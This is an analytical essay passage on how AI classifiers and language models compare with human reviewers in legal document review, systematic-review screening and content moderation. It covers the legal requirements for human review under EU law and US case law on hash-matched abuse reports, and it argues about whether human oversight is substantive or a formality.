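Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, describe an earlier test of aiR on 1,600 emails and attachments from a closed regulatory matter. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so the results may understate what current models can do. The researchers revised its instructions twice after trying them on small batches. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and supplied the reference labels. The published version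 in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy gives these results:

| aiR's rating | Documents | Responsive, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

If only the documents rated "relevant" count as selected, recall is 83.9% and precision is 84.7%. An excerpt released before publication gave recall as 89%. Counting the borderline documents too raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%.

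These ratings also suggest having reviewers read only the 384 borderline and error documents, 24% of the total. If they judged them all correctly, recall would be 98% and precision 87% (calculated here). Even if they recognised only 66% of the responsive ones, as the contract lawyers did in the Redgrave study, recall would rise to 93%. Such reviewers raise recall when they check documents the tool would otherwise leave out, but lower it when they filter the tool's selections.

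Precision was far higher than the 28.6% in the later study, largely because responsive documents made up 35% of the sample, compared with 7.3%. At a prevalence of 7.3%, with the same recall and rate of false flags, aiR's precision would have been about 45%. High precision is still possible at low prevalence, since the best TREC entries in 2009 averaged 85% on much rarer material.

Keeling and colleagues say that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers and wrongly flagged fewer documents, but readers can't check this because the article doesn't give the reviewers' recall or precision. The reference labels also came from lawyers who had led the original review, and only one of them judged each document.

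The study gives clearer evidence about information that people had and the tool lacked. For one topic, only documents from 2023 counted. Because the tool didn't have each file's recorded date, only 17 of the 93 documents it tagged were correct. It also did poorly on a set of industry workpapers. It processed only the text extracted from each file, which didn't show whether checklist boxes were ticked, and it couldn't use the cover pages that gave reviewers context. The researchers abandoned that part of the test after trying the tool on a sample.

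Software can fix some of these problems without a person reading the documents. It can filter by date before the model runs, or join each cover page to its document. Where nobody has set up such fixes, a reviewer can correct errors that the model can't detect. These errors are easier to plan for than most, because a team can send every document of a certain type to a reviewer without relying on the model's confidence.

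### Screening research papers

Systematic reviews often keep an abstract if either of two screeners wants it, which is the opposite of how the human filter works. The second screener can then catch a paper that the first one missed. A language model could replace the second screener or both.

In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao and colleagues tested their own system, otto-SR, against pairs of people. Otto-SR found 96.7% of eligible studies and the human pairs found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of ineligible studies. But the human pairs in Gartlehner's randomised trial did much better, missing only 3% of relevant studies, about the same share as otto-SR. The two tests used different papers and procedures, so this comparison is rough, but it shows how much a model's advantage over people depends on which people it is compared with.

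A model can be a useful second screener without being better than a person. It has to find papers that the person misses. If either can keep an abstract,

share missed by the pair = share the person misses × share of those the model also misses.

Single screeners in Gartlehner's trial missed 13% of relevant papers. If a model misses 10% and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the two together would miss 1.3%. If the model misses half of the papers that the person misses, they would together miss 6.5%, which is half as many as the person alone but more than twice as many as the human pairs in the trial.

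The drawback is extra reading. In a set of 2,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, a model that wrongly keeps 10% of the other 1,900 would add as many as 190 papers for someone to read in full, and would find between about 6 and 12 relevant ones that would otherwise be missed. That may be reasonable for a review that will guide medical treatment but excessive for a quick survey of a field.

The rule for combining the answers matters more here than small differences in accuracy. If the person's and the model's errors were unrelated, the pair would miss about 22% of relevant papers when both had to approve an abstract, compared with 1.3% when approval from either was enough. In the Redgrave study, a document likewise had to pass both the tool and a contract lawyer.

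A team can also ask the person to recheck each abstract that the model kept but the person rejected. This avoids reading all 190 papers in full, but as with blind review, a different screener who can't see either decision would be a better judge.

Existing results seldom show how much a model would add as a second screener. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI tool made 23 of its 29 errors on the 138 abstracts that two people agreed about. A team using it as a second screener would therefore have had to resolve many disagreements in which the person was right. To judge whether that effort was worthwhile, the team would need to know how many relevant papers the tool caught that a single person missed.

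## What do human reviewers provide besides accurate labels?

A company might keep reviewers who are no more accurate than its classifier for several reasons. A law may require a person to make the decision, users may need someone who can correct a mistake, and someone has to decide what a rule means in a case its writers never considered. People may also accept a decision more readily when a person makes it. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence.

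### What the law requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's software may remove a post without anyone looking at it. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform can't base solely on automated means. People who reported a post that stayed up can complain too. Other European laws set different requirements:

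| Law | What it covers | Role for people |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Disputes over uploads blocked or removed for copyright | A person must review the decision |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Technical measures against terrorist content | Safeguards against wrongful removal, particularly human oversight and verification |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | No decision based solely on automation, with exceptions such as those another law authorises |

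On the usual reading, none of these laws requires a platform to check every removal by hand, and they leave open how much the human reviewer must do. A trained employee who approves answers drafted by software might count as supervising the software's answers. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a similar arrangement in consumer credit, that an agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally made the choice.

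In American lawsuits, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each response to a request for documents, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the response complies with the rules. The court must penalize a lawyer who certifies wrongly without a good excuse. The rule doesn't require anyone to read every document, so it doesn't rule out a process like LinkedIn's, in which software made the final decisions on responsiveness. But the lawyer needs grounds for trusting the process. An elusion test showing 100% recall, as in the Redgrave study, would be poor grounds for anyone who knows what the test leaves out.

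### When nobody has opened the file

Having a person look at a file can have legal consequences even when it adds almost no information. US law doesn't require technology companies to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. Google's trained reviewers view and classify images, and its software stores a "hash", a string of characters calculated from the file. The software then looks for matching hashes in other users' files. According to the opinion in *United States v. Lowers*, published by FindLaw, Google sometimes has a reviewer open a matching file before reporting it and sometimes doesn't, and it discloses which in each report.

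Police may need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged if nobody at the company opened it first. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. Courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as the company's search when nobody there opened the file.

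Whether a provider's employee has viewed a file can affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), Google had reported four email attachments that no employee had opened, and an officer viewed them without a warrant. The court held that the officer went further than Google because he learned what the images showed, when Google's report had given only a category, and because he was the first person to look at Wilson's copies. It threw out the conviction. A California state court had ruled the other way on the same four images a year earlier. By the time of the federal case, the San Diego task force that had investigated Wilson was getting a warrant whenever the provider hadn't viewed the images.

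Federal appeals courts are now evenly divided on exact matches:

| Do police need a warrant to open an exact match that nobody viewed? | Courts |
|---|---|
| Yes | Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits |
| No | Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |

The Eleventh Circuit joined the second group in July 2026. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) reasoned that a Google employee had already viewed and classified an identical file, so the officer who opened Brillhart's copy learned nothing important. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the case note *CA11*, that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had relied on the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching. The other three courts compared the file to a sealed envelope, whose exact contents nobody knows until someone opens it.

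Accurate matching shows only that two files are the same, not that the first was classified correctly. If a reviewer mislabelled a legal photograph, the software would repeat the mistake in every account that contained a copy. A second person's check matters most when an image enters the database, because later matches depend on that decision. Reviewers are also needed for new images, which have no match. In the process Newsom describes, a Google employee reviews a suspicious file by hand if its hash isn't in the database.

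The case for skipping human review is weaker when the software also accepts near matches. In *United States v. Johnson*, Judge Pan (2026) explains that Google's video tool can flag slightly modified copies and videos that match known material only in part. She knew of no court that had treated an inexact match as a private search, and left the question open. Wisconsin's supreme court came close to doing so in January 2026, when it ruled that police could open a video Snapchat had flagged automatically. Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* reports that the court rejected the argument that only a human can carry out a private search. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) notes that the national center had matched the video to "visually similar files". The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for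 *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the defendant asked the Court to hear the case.

A lack of human review doesn't always help the defendant. In Johnson's case, a detective had opened three or four of about 220 files before he applied for a warrant. A magistrate judge told him he didn't need one, and the appeals court allowed the evidence partly because he had relied on that advice in good faith. In Lowers's case, the court found the search unlawful but let the conviction stand because police had found the disputed evidence months later through other events, according to Carolina Journal's *Court touts digital privacy rights, yet upholds NC child porn ruling*. In both cases, the lack of human review led to years of litigation but didn't change the verdict.

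Police can avoid this dispute if a company employee opens the file first, as Yahoo's reviewers did with all 241 images and videos the company reported in Brillhart's case. However, this means one more person has to see the material. In *Blocker v. United States*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether users authorise warrantless police searches when they accept a provider's terms of service. If they do, police may not need to rely on the company's own search, which would make the employee's review less important.

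Human review could also help police choose which reports to investigate first. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that officers received more reports than they could handle and struggled to tell which ones might lead them to a child in danger. A reviewer who notes that an image appears to be new gives officers information they can't get from a match to a known file.

### Appeals and outside dispute bodies

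Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission has reported that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Their rulings don't bind the platforms. Some users won by default, because one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, finds for the user if the platform doesn't supply the post.

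As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, a success rate of about half doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong. In this invented example, two platforms each remove a million posts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals that should succeed | 50% | 50% |

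Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but the same share of appeals should succeed on both platforms. The success rate depends on which users appeal. Outside bodies see an even less typical set of cases, because many users give up before reaching them and platforms can reverse their most obvious mistakes first.

Appeals are still an efficient way to use reviewers. Suppose Platform A's reviewers are right 90% of the time. If they check the 8,000 appeals, they correct 3,600 wrongful removals and mistakenly restore 400 posts. If they check 8,000 removals at random instead, they correct about 144 and mistakenly restore about 784. Reviewing appeals improves the results, while random review makes them worse, because users have already picked out many of the mistakes in the appeals queue. However, the other 16,000 wrongful removals never reach a reviewer.

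An appeal can also fail because the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake. In *Mention of the Taliban in News Reporting*, the Oversight Board describes a news post that Meta removed. The user appealed, and a second reviewer also judged that it broke the rules. Meta then placed it in a queue for possible wrongful removals, but fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue and nobody reviewed the post. Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case. The right to a human decision did little for this user until someone with more time and knowledge of the policy reviewed the post.

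### Deciding what a rule means

Human reviewers can also interpret what a speaker meant and why someone posted the speech. Two Meta reviewers disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech about hanging officials. Meta bans threats that could lead to death, but the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) concluded that the post was allowed because the speaker was using a metaphor and a news outlet had posted the speech to inform people. The Board consulted experts, who explained that Pakistani politicians commonly use such heated language.

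When the outlet posted the video, Meta's exception for raising awareness of threats appeared only in its internal guidance for reviewers. Meta later added it to the public rules, as the Board had recommended in another case. Besides labeling the post, people had decided that news reports of threats deserved different treatment, applied that idea to an unclear case and told users about it. Meta also has to consider whether it can apply each Board decision to identical posts in a similar context.

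The two ordinary reviewers didn't provide this interpretation. If their opposite decisions both became training labels, a classifier would learn nothing useful about the exception. A classifier or a new reviewer could learn what to do next time only from a settled decision and the reasons for it. Specialists considered the post partly because the account was in cross-check, a Meta program that gives certain accounts an extra review. If an ordinary user had posted it, the review might have ended with the second reviewer, who found a violation.

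A language model could probably apply the awareness exception to many news reports if someone wrote the exception into its instructions, but Neumann and colleagues argue that writing instructions can't replace the discussion that produces and revises a rule. The instructions of the company that developed the model also take priority over the platform's, so the model may not follow the platform's instructions if the two conflict. Moderators may then reword a rule to suit what the model can apply, and over time the community's policy could depend on the model's limitations. Some moderators may also keep the instructions secret so that users can't evade them.

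Human moderation has some of the same problems. Meta's reviewers worked from unpublished guidance, and companies simplify rules so that thousands of contractors can apply them quickly. A published prompt could be more open than an internal manual. A model could help people revise a policy by finding posts that two versions of a rule would treat differently. But someone still has to choose between the versions, and a record of past decisions can't settle whether a platform should now value news reporting more highly or be less tolerant of violent language.

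### Do users prefer a human decision?

Experiments on whether human review makes moderation seem more legitimate have had mixed results. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it.

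In *Shall AI Moderators Be Made Visible?* (2022), Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues had people use a simulated social network for two days. Participants trusted a moderation decision less when the site attributed it to AI than when it attributed it to other users, especially if the removed comment was ambiguous. But they didn't consider the AI's decisions less fair or less objective.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI Moderates Online Content*, found that users trusted AI moderators as much as human ones overall. Their 676 participants saw posts that a human, an AI system or both had supposedly classified as hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Letting users give feedback to the algorithm increased their trust because it gave them a greater sense of control. A platform might therefore gain some acceptance by letting people respond to a decision, whether a human or an AI made it.

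All three experiments predate the language models that platforms now use. Participants also judged decisions about other people's posts, and someone who has lost a business account may care much more about reaching a person. The results give some support for expert review of ambiguous cases, but they don't support the idea that users will accept any decision a contractor has approved. Advertising human review to gain users' trust would be misleading if the reviewer has no real chance to disagree with the software.

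### Oversight as a formality

Ben Green (2022) makes this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that they expect people to catch errors that research suggests people often can't. He also argued that requiring a human overseer can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency or vendor blame the person who approved its output when it fails. M. C. Elish (2019) called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

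In the experiments described earlier, people often followed an AI's wrong advice, which supports the first part of Green's argument. But Sekwenz and colleagues found that people did this less often when they were shown arguments for and against several laws, so the outcome also depends on how a company designs the work. Human review may be better suited to complaints than to routine approval, because a user who complains gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the machine.

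Defenders of human review reply that it can work if reviewers have enough time, the authority to overrule the machine and a record of how well they use that authority. At 320 posts an hour, the pace in the earlier queue example, a reviewer has about 11 seconds for each post. That may be enough to judge an obvious nude photograph, but not to consider a parliamentary speech in its political context. European data-protection regulators' guidance on the GDPR requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so that the review isn't a token gesture.

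The share of decisions that reviewers overrule is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 machine decisions, 100 of which are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overruled | 60 | 7 |
| Correct decisions overruled | 9 | 62 |
| Total overruled | 69 | 69 |
| Errors left after review | 49 | 155 |

Reviewers A and B both overrule 6.9% of decisions, but A halves the number of errors while B increases it. A very low overrule rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean the machine is excellent or the reviewer approves everything. Planted test items can distinguish these cases if they include both right and wrong machine decisions. Without them, neither the company nor a regulator can know whether the review is more than a formality.

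Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and would let the public review that justification. Griffin and Stallman (2024) similarly argue that Article 20(6) should mean systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who can improve the automated system, rather than a large workforce that confirms individual decisions.

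Neumann and colleagues argue that AI should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. But adding a person creates accountability only if that person controls enough of the process. A lawyer who signs under Rule 26(g) can order another sample, change the search or delay handing over the documents. A contracted moderator can usually change the outcome of only one post at a time, so blaming the moderator for a badly set threshold would give the people who set it no reason to fix it.
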